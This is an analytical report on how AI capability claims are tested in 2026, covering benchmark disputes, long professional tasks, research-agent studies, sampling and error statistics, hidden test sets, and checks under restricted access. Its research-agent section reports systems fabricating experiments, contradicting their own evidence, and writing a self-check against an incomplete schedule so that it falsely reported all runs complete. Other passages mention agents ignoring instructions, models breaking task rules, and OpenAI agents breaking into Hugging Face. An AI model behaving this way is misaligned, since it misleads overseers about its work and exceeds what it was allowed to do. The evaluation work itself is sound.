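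If these ratings use Chatbot Arena's formula, an 80-point rise means judges would prefer the new model's work about 61% of the time, and an 80-point fall means about 39%. Both tests are meant to represent professional work, so even "better at office tasks" would describe OpenAI's improvement too broadly.

The Decoder agreed with the index's critics that existing benchmarks hadn't captured Astra's advance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a generational leap, and users praised its coding, its use of computers and tools, and its ability to keep working on long tasks. Independent evidence supports part of this, since Astra also beat Sol by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness.

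Coding is a less clear case. Astra scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, level with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 and three points behind Fable 5.1. This doesn't suggest that Astra was far ahead of other available models at coding, though it may still have improved a lot on Sol.

Later versions of the index don't settle the argument. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 the day after the launch, with harder tasks and more private questions, so Astra's later score of 57 isn't comparable with the 61. Only scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same newer version could show whether the tie was limited to the old one. By late November the index had reached version 5.0.1, and the leading models were again close. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led at maximum effort, but that the top models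 tied at 62 with Fable at a more ordinary setting.

### Long professional assignments

Many tests of professional work leave out a large part of the job. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) built one of the broadest, GDPval, from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, and found that frontier models were improving on it roughly linearly. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to come with gains in real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, in their view even high scores wouldn't imply that AI could take over whole digital professions.

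In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx to fill this gap. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and software. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which the model works on a mock private-equity purchase of a majority stake in a snack company and must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. A GDPval prompt would include those facts. Models get up to eight hours per task. The score is the share of successes over three attempts, with every field counting equally.

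Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* gives these results for the top five of the 20 models tested:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | not given |

The order is uncertain. If the 206 tasks are treated as a simple random sample, a score of 12% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, twice Opus 5.5's lead over Carbon. The order also depends on refusals, because safety filters in the Claude and GPT models lowered their scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model behaves as intended). TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo* reports that without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra comes first, and GPT-6.1 Sol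 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both overtake Carbon. Like Claude's refusals of the scrambled competition problems, these refusals are poor evidence that the models can't do the tasks.

The scores in law and finance are more striking, because every model got zero in law and only Carbon got above zero in finance. The 206 tasks cover 11 fields, so a field has about 19 tasks on average. A model that could do 15% of all such legal tasks would have roughly a 5% chance of failing all 19 in a random sample, so a zero doesn't prove complete inability. Models would also score zero if the legal tasks had faulty marking rules, as many software tasks in SWE-bench Pro did. Scores for lawyers and accountants on the same tasks would help to rule out faulty marking.

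The 14 companies that supplied the tasks also sell training data to AI developers. They know their fields, but they have an interest in showing how much the developers' models still have to learn.

Strict marking partly explains the low scores on some other professional tests. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 spreadsheet requests from 13 domains. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. To succeed, an attempt had to meet every criterion for its task, and tasks had about 11.3 criteria each. If the criteria were independent, a chance of about 92% of meeting each one would be enough to produce Argon's score, because 0.92 to the power of 11.3 is 0.39. An employer might accept a workbook that is 92% right and correct the errors, or might find it worse than having no workbook if nobody can tell where the errors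 are.

### Research problems without a known answer

Scientific research is even less like an exam, because nobody knows the answer in advance. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine AI systems on the same 15 research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The problems included reducing the computation needed for a method of simulating molecules and finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The systems had internet access, powerful computers, no time limit, and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

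None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the numbers in the paper contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 reported work the system had never done.

The share of individual conditions that each system met is more informative than the uniform zero:

| System | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers meeting every integrity condition (of 15) |
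|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

Some of the conditions concern record-keeping more than science. Required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, were inadequate in 128 papers, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets. It is fair to fault the systems for missing records, because the instructions stated every condition, but a paper can lack a planning file and still contain a sound result.

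GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. It marked each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed. Favouritism towards its own work could have widened Astra's lead over the others, but it can't explain why no paper passed, since Astra's own papers failed too. Overly harsh marking is a bigger threat to that result. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each condition, a perfect paper with 50 conditions would pass only 36% of the time. Inc. Russia reports that human scientists agreed with the judge on the direction of the research in every case, but on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases.

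Nobody had pursued these directions before, so there are no human papers on them to grade in the same way. Some good human papers would probably fail at least one condition too. Far fewer are likely to describe experiments that never took place, so the integrity failures are the most damaging part of the result.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts. In 58, the system accepted weak checks of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program that checked the runs against that incomplete schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. In 34 attempts, the system described a missed requirement in its paper instead of trying to fix it.

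Peter Kirgis and colleagues had found much the same in July 2026 with human reviewers. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data have changed. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original researchers then reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar a* (2026).

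The agents' main problem was following through on their ideas. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by the research team, reports that the reviewers found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. The agents responded to objections in their own automated reviews by adding caveats and carrying on. Both finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

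The reviewers graded only two papers and knew that AI had written them. They had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. The exact marks are therefore open to doubt, but the team could see the unspent budgets and ignored instructions in the logs.

A larger experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* describes 936 studies that AI agents working for 35 laboratories produced on the platform alphaXiv between August and November 2026. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human preprints, without knowing which were which. They gave the agents 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the humans 7.00. The humans scored higher for novelty, by 7.45 to 7.05.

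The agents in this experiment had advantages that Lee's didn't. They chose their own hypotheses, often small variations on existing tests, and reviewed one another's work. Some reran experiments and publicly withdrew mistaken claims, the sort of checking that Lee and colleagues found missing. But the high marks for rigour came from AI judges, and a paper can look rigorous while describing experiments that nobody ran. Until human experts mark a sample, the result is better evidence that agents can write convincing papers than that the papers are sound.

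### What the unevenness means

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on others. On this view, high scores mainly show which problems developers have trained for. Marcus would expect the score of zero in law on GDPx and Astra's losses on several tests.

The results for unpublished research problems fit his view less well. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 met 60% of the scientists' conditions, excluding those about integrity, while Opus 5 met 67% and Opus 5.5 met 80%. No developer could have trained on the answers, because they didn't exist. Developers may have trained their models on similar kinds of work, but the improvement would still be transfer to new problems.

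Others accept that the progress is real but call it jagged: a model can be better than experts at one task and surprisingly poor at another that people find easier. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Thezvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems, but adds that it has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, granted that the company had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with. People who consider jaggedness the main fact tend to distrust any single index, because an average is a poor guide to how well a model will do the task a particular customer needs done.

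Those who see general progress can point to the correlations between tests. A model that improves on one test usually improves on most of them, and the first factor remained the largest after Zhu adjusted for release date. They could also argue that the 12% score on eight-hour assignments will rise. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the score as a permanent limit, but later improvement doesn't help a company that wants the work done now.

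The failures on long tasks may also have a common cause, even though they occur in different fields. Kirgis's agents ignored explicit limits on the length of the paper, and nearly all the papers in Lee's study lacked required records. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. A model could fail in any of these ways while knowing the subject well. If models do badly at law, finance and research largely because they lose track of requirements over many hours, fixing that one weakness could raise scores in all three fields.

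SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, which will give some indication of who is right. A rise across all 11 fields, including law and finance, would support the view that progress is general. A rise only in the fields where developers had bought training data would support Marcus's view, but outsiders would need to know what data the developers had bought to check for this pattern.

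## What does a sound test across problem families require?

Higher scores in all 11 fields of GDPx would be good evidence of general progress only if those fields fairly represent professional work. Any test used to support a broad claim must likewise represent the range of work that the claim covers. A sound test samples many problem families of about equal difficulty, and it hides its questions from developers while letting outsiders check as much of the rest as possible. Few benchmarks come close to meeting these requirements.

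### What most benchmarks leave out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how well they support the claims people make with them. The team, led from the University of Oxford, began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out unsuitable ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522, rejected 77 and answered a fixed set of questions about the remaining 445.

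| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some questions at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |

Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of the ability they tested. Nearly half of the definitions given were for abilities without an agreed meaning, such as harmlessness.

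The shortage of random sampling matters most for claims about a whole subject. Many teams reuse whatever questions are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, where contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because only 46 articles had two reviewers, who agreed moderately well (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it can't show how common these faults are in developers' own tests.

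Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark creators: define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study the errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. They apply these to GSM8K and judge it generally valid for school mathematics. They are less satisfied with treating a GSM8K score as evidence of logical reasoning, which covers far more than school problems.

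### Building a test of mathematical reasoning

If a developer claims that its model reasons well about mathematics, an evaluator first has to decide which problems the claim covers. One reasonable choice is undergraduate mathematics, written in English, with a tool for running code but no internet access. This leaves out research problems and questions that depend on a diagram, so the result won't support conclusions about either.

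Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union give similar advice in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They recommend defining the ability before testing it, stating what the definition excludes, and measuring the ability's component skills separately.

The next step is to list the families. The evaluator could combine ten topics, such as geometry, probability and linear algebra, with four kinds of task: calculating an answer, proving a statement, finding the mistake in a proof, and turning a practical situation into equations. This gives 40 families. Writing the list before seeing any results prevents the evaluator from dropping a family because the model did badly on it.

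The evaluator then randomly picks 20 of the 40 families and, for each one, 25 questions from a large pool. Every pool should draw on several sources, because questions from one textbook tend to share tricks and wording. A few of the questions should appear in altered versions, to check that the model can still solve them after small changes.

Before the model sees the questions, the evaluator writes down the model version, harness, reasoning effort, number of attempts and marking rule, and decides how to count refusals and unfinished answers. The evaluator should tune the harness only on separate practice questions. The International Network advises using the same marking rule and graders for every model, but it accepts different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also advises checking automatic marks against human marks on a representative sample.

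Proofs need extra care, because a language model will probably have to mark most of them. *K-Bench* showed that a judge can favour its own work. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that when judges differ in which systems they favour, only more judges, not more questions, can reduce the resulting error.

The evaluator should report the score for each problem family and show the lowest score beside the mean. Suppose model A scores 75% in all 20 families, while model B scores 95% in 15 of them and 15% in the other five. Both have a mean of 75%, but B's scores don't fit the claim that it reasons well about mathematics in general.

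### Why more families matter more than more questions

A model's result on one question depends on its average ability across the subject, on how much better or worse it is in that family, and on the particular question. Averaging over *K* families with *n* questions each reduces the last two sources of variation at different rates. The variance of the mean score is roughly

σ_F² / *K* + σ_Q² / (*Kn*),

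where σ_F is the standard deviation between families and σ_Q is the standard deviation between questions in the same family. Adding questions to the existing families reduces only the second term.

Suppose σ_F is 15 points and σ_Q is 45 points. The second value is about what right-or-wrong marking produces when a model answers 72% of questions correctly. With a budget of 500 questions, the evaluator has these options:

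| Families | Questions in each | Standard error of the mean (points) | Standard error of one family's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 25 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.9 | 14.2 |

With five families, the variance is 225/5 + 2,025/500 = 49, and the standard error is its square root, 7.0 points. Writing ten times as many questions for the same five families would reduce it only to 6.7. Spreading the original 500 questions over 20 families would reduce it to 3.9.

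The last column shows that each family's score becomes less precise as the number of families grows. The lowest score also tends to be too low, for the same reason that the best of many runs tends to be too high. If a model were equally good at all 20 families, its lowest score would still be about 17 points too low on average. The evaluator should therefore retest the weakest few families on fresh questions before concluding that the model is bad at them. With 100 new questions per family, the standard error of each family's score falls to 4.5 points.

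New families also cost more than new questions, since each one may need its own experts and marking rule. If preparing a family costs *c* times as much as writing a question, the most precise mean for a given budget comes from using about

*n* = (σ_Q / σ_F) × √*c*

questions per family. When a family costs as much to prepare as 25 questions, this is 3 × 5 = 15 questions.

These results assume, among other things, a standard deviation of 15 points between families. That figure is illustrative, and an evaluator would need a pilot test to estimate the real value. If a model performed more evenly across families, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error would be 3.0 points with five families and 2.3 with 20, so adding families would improve precision only slightly.

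The formula also assumes that the evaluator draws families at random from a very large number of them. If the claim covers only the 40 families on the list and the evaluator tests 20 of them, the first term is multiplied by 1 − 20/40, and the standard error falls from 3.9 to 3.1 points. Testing all 40 would remove the first term and leave a standard error of 2.0 points.

The most doubtful assumption is that a model's strengths in different problem families are independent. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks with different capability labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed about as closely as benchmarks with the same label. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a label.

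The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that 20 multiple-choice families might give much less information than 20 families in varied formats. A model that is good at multiple choice would score higher than its mathematical ability warrants in all of them. If this made the family effects correlate at 0.2, the standard error for 20 families would be 7.6 points instead of 3.9, and adding more multiple-choice families could not bring it below 6.7. Including proofs and practical problems in the list reduces this risk.

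### Clustered standard errors

The usual formula for a standard error ignores families. For a score of 72% on 500 questions it gives 2.0 points, whether the questions come from one family or from 500. Clustered standard errors take the grouping into account. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula as

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/*N*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where *N* is the total number of questions, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same family, and *s̄* is the overall mean. The sum covers every such pair, in both orders.

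If a model is good at a family, most of its scores there are above the mean, so most of the products are positive. Most are also positive if it is bad at the family, because multiplying two negative deviations gives a positive number. The standard error therefore grows when the model tends to get questions in a family right or wrong together. Otherwise, the products roughly cancel and the standard error is close to the usual one.

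For example, suppose a model scores 90%, 85%, 70%, 60% and 55% on five families of 100 questions each. The mean is 72%, and the clustered standard error is 6.1 points, three times the usual one. The clustered formula gives too low a value when there are few clusters, and multiplying by √(5/4) to correct for this gives 6.8 points. Five families also give only a rough estimate of the variation between them, so the 95% interval should extend 2.78 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The resulting interval is 53% to 91%, compared with 68% to 76% under the usual method.

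Corrections this large also occur with real data. Miller compared the two methods on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the results and measures how much the mean varies.

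NIST's *New Report* demonstrates a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, on three benchmarks and 22 AI models. A mixed model can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. If the evaluator includes family effects, the mixed model also pulls extreme family scores towards the average, which partly corrects a lowest score that is too low. The method needs more assumptions about the data, though NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them.

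NIST's results also show why it helps to run each question several times. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. Compared with the logic problems, performance on the table problems varied less across runs of the same question but more from one question to another. A user could avoid the kinds of table question that models reliably get wrong, but would find it harder to avoid errors that appear in only some runs of the same logic question.

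### Making the families equally difficult

Model B's five weak families might contain harder questions. Unless the evaluator matches difficulty across families, the scores reflect the choice of questions as well as the model's strengths.

The most direct way to match difficulty across families is to give the questions to people with a suitable background, such as final-year mathematics students, and select questions so that the students do equally well in every family. This is expensive because the evaluator needs results for hundreds of questions, and each question needs many students. If 30 students try a question and 60% solve it, the standard error is still about 9 points.

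Asking the question writers to rate difficulty takes less work but is unreliable. NIST found only a weak relationship between the writers' difficulty labels on GPQA Diamond and how hard the questions were for the 22 models. People and models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

An evaluator can also match the families using older models' scores. This takes little work, but it can hide the weakness the test is meant to find. Suppose older models solve 60% of olympiad algebra problems and 60% of school geometry problems. An evaluator who matched on those scores would treat the two sets as equally difficult. A new model that scored 80% on both would look equally good at algebra and geometry, although a mathematician would see it was much weaker at geometry. Older models are more useful for finding questions that are too easy or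 too hard to distinguish between models.

A third approach is to rate what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for this, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" might get a 4 for logic and a 0 for understanding other people's minds.

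OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people; the average agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that the prediction ranks a question the model answered correctly above one it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC averaged 0.84 on tasks like those in the training data, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

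A language model that the researchers trained to predict success from a question's text did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones, and its accuracy dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over to other kinds of problems, though a score of 0.75 still means ordering one such pair in four incorrectly. That is too unreliable for judging single questions, but good enough to help match large groups of them.

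In the mathematics test, the evaluator could choose algebra and geometry questions with similar ratings for logic, quantitative reasoning, knowledge and length. Their spatial reasoning ratings should be allowed to differ, because spatial reasoning is part of what makes geometry a separate family. If the model still does worse at geometry, weak spatial reasoning is a likely cause.

The scales need more work before evaluators use them on the newest models. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and even at level 5 the best models solved a fair share of the questions. The benchmarks contained too few extremely hard questions to show where those models would usually fail. For now, a reasonable compromise is to collect human scores for some questions in every family and use demand ratings to choose the others. *Scales++* (2025) used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions,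 which could help an evaluator who can't run 500.

### ARC Prize's hidden test sets

A well-designed sample loses much of its value once developers can train on the questions. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* deals with this by dividing the tasks in its ARC-AGI benchmarks into three sets:

| Set | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the model provider's servers during a test | Official scores for leading models |
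| Private | A few trusted parties | The ARC Prize competition |

The second set is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to a provider's servers to test its model. Providers must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some of it may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

ARC Prize calls a score "verified" only if it comes from the hidden tasks through its official process. It usually tests commercial models only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that they have to build products that work generally and so have less reason to train for one test. Independent teams can submit open-source systems, which ARC Prize inspects and runs itself. It accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

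ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This works for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier. On ARC-AGI-3 the public tasks are harder, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap. The comparison is also uninformative when a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

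ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but says that donors get no access to the hidden tasks and no influence over testing. Three academics review its methods, though not each result. Its published policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000, which lets outsiders notice that all 12 of the GPT-6 Astra runs in September cost more than that at list prices. ARC Prize either made an exception or hasn't updated the page.

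A government evaluator can also keep test data away from developers. In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out a programme in which developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment. The programme is starting with three image-analysis tasks, so it can't yet check claims about mathematics.

### Private questions and public methods

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders couldn't have found most of FrontierMath's faulty problems because they couldn't see them. They also have to trust that the evaluator chose the questions fairly. This is a particular concern with Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and sells training data to developers whose models might appear on them.

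The Stanford-led paper *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes a compromise in which a benchmark's content stays private but its design is public. The content includes the questions, the answers, the marking rule and the method of combining scores. The design includes a definition of the ability being tested and the evidence that the test measures it.

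Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the US college admission test, as their model. Its questions are secret, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Keeping AI tests secret is harder, because a company can record every question an evaluator sends to its servers, while a student remembers only a few. They therefore also recommend replacing the questions regularly.

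The paper acknowledges two opposing views. Some researchers want everything public because hidden parts favour people with privileged access. They would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. Others think secrecy matters more than letting outsiders reproduce a result, since models can memorise anything they see.

The compromise is sensible for the questions and answers, but hiding the marking rule seems a mistake. Researchers could discover how much the marking rule mattered on FLARE only because the code was public. Truong and colleagues worry that developers will train their models to exploit a known rule, as they can with Chatbot Arena's ratings. That danger is real when people vote for the answer they like, but much smaller in a mathematics test with exact answers, where the surest way to score well is to solve the problem. The evaluator could also let a few independent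 mathematicians inspect the hidden questions, and publish the questions once they are no longer in use.

Some secrecy about the families could also help. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which an employer tells a worker that one of two sets of performance measures will determine the reward, but not which one, so the worker has to spread effort across all the measures. The advantage depends on conditions that may not hold for AI companies, such as the worker's dislike of risk. But an evaluator could easily try it by publishing the list of 40 families and keeping secret which 20 the next test will use. A developer that trained for only a few families would then risk being tested mostly on others.

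## What can outsiders check when access is limited?

Even a well-designed test requires access to the right model. Some developers sell their strongest models with filters that block certain questions, and some announce results from models that nobody outside the company can use. Outsiders can still check part of a claim about these models, but how much depends largely on terms the developer sets.

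### A model that hands questions to another

In June 2026, several organisations tested Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more restricted Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5. Filters screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, flagged prompts never reached Fable. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the switch was recorded only in a separate log entry. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

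Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as Fable's. Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, most of them science questions, and the blended score of 64.9 put Fable in first place. Vals AI published two sets of scores, which were almost equal on its general index and very far apart on science:

| Test | Refusals retried on Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
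|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

A blended score measures how good the answers will be for customers who don't mind which model writes them. Counting refusals as failures measures how often Fable itself answers correctly, which matters to customers whose software has no fallback. The two scores are practically the same for an accountant, but the 94th place is more relevant to a chemist who needs Fable itself.

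Neither score measures how much science Fable knows, but together they allow a rough estimate. If both come from the same set of answers, Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions after Fable had refused them. Fable therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because it got 55.6% right. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was between 89% and 100%. That would fit a very strong science model, but the filters blocked particular kinds of question, and Fable might have done worse on those.

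Agents' Last Exam addresses this by also comparing models on only the tasks that Fable completed alone. On those tasks, Fable passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. This is the fairest comparison because every model faced the same tasks, but it leaves out the subjects the filters block. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall.

These numbers are slightly inconsistent. The evaluators said Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which would give an overall rate of 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15% of tasks. Perhaps the 35% includes tasks that didn't count towards the final score.

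ARC Prize, which runs one of the most careful outside checks, didn't test Fable 5. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and ARC Prize wouldn't share its hidden test set on those terms. It offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

Even a complete set of scores might not have stayed valid for long, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, and a later evaluator could then get a different score from an unchanged model. Testing without the filters would solve that problem, but the public can't use the unfiltered model.

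### Proofs from an unreleased model

Outsiders can check some results without access to the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and TNW's coverage. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

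A Lean proof spells out every step in code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. A sceptical mathematician can run the check on an ordinary computer without trusting OpenAI or its model. The mathematician still has to read the formal statement, because Lean doesn't check whether it matches the claim in the manuscript. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero. A theorem about 1/*x* could therefore pass the check at *x* = 0 because of this convention rather than the mathematics in the manuscript.

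Outsiders can't tell from the proofs how often the model fails, no matter how many of the proofs are correct. If the model attempted 1,000 problems and produced 722 correct manuscripts, it succeeded about 72% of the time. If it attempted 100,000, it failed more than 99% of the time. Either model would be impressive, but only the first would be a dependable research assistant. The proofs also don't record how much people helped, for instance by picking promising problems or telling the model which of its ideas to pursue.

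One dispute in biology is mainly about human help. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

Another laboratory can test whether the enzymes work as described, but that wouldn't show who discovered what. Claude could have helped by proposing the central idea, or by working out the consequences of an idea the scientists gave it. The full, dated conversations would be much better evidence of what Claude contributed. An even better test would be to give the model only the literature published before the discovery and see whether it reaches the same conclusion, although one success in an unknown number of tries would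 be weak evidence of reliability.

Epoch AI fixed the problems and the budget before its FrontierMath Erdős run, so outsiders know how many problems the successes came from. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 2.9%. The problems are associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician known for posing questions that are easy to state and very hard to answer. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the model's success rate on similar problems is wide, from about 0.4% to 10%.

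Astra reportedly solved five Erdős problems across all attempts. Announcing that total would have been accurate, but it would probably have given readers a much higher opinion of the model than "2 of 68". Five is a reasonable number to quote when the question is whether the model can ever solve such problems, but somebody deciding whether to pay for another run should use the fixed-budget result.

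Astra's rate doesn't apply to the model behind the 722 manuscripts, which may be considerably stronger. Nor does it contradict Astra's score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where every problem has an answer that somebody already knew. But OpenAI could produce a comparable number for its unreleased model, without showing an outsider how the model works, by letting the outsider choose the problems and the budget and by publishing every outcome.

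### What independence requires

An outside evaluator isn't necessarily independent. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter about the minimum conditions for independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter called for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings.

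These conditions mainly concern money. For a capability score, it also matters whether the evaluator can test the right version of the model, publish an unwelcome result, and keep control of the questions. Two cases show why looking at money alone is not enough.

OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the answers, yet Epoch AI still published a much lower score for the released o3 than OpenAI's headline score. Epoch AI could check the score despite this financial tie because it could run the model itself once OpenAI had released it.

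The second is METR's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. CNBC (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor investigated and that METR accepted no payment from OpenAI. But the investigators had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI at first allowed two days, then invited them back twice. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

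METR therefore depended much less on OpenAI's money than Epoch AI had, but it had trouble examining everything it needed to. Because the report was about an incident, more access might have changed its account of what the agents did but would not have affected any benchmark score. Capability evaluators also have trouble examining everything they need to when time is short, because good elicitation is slow.

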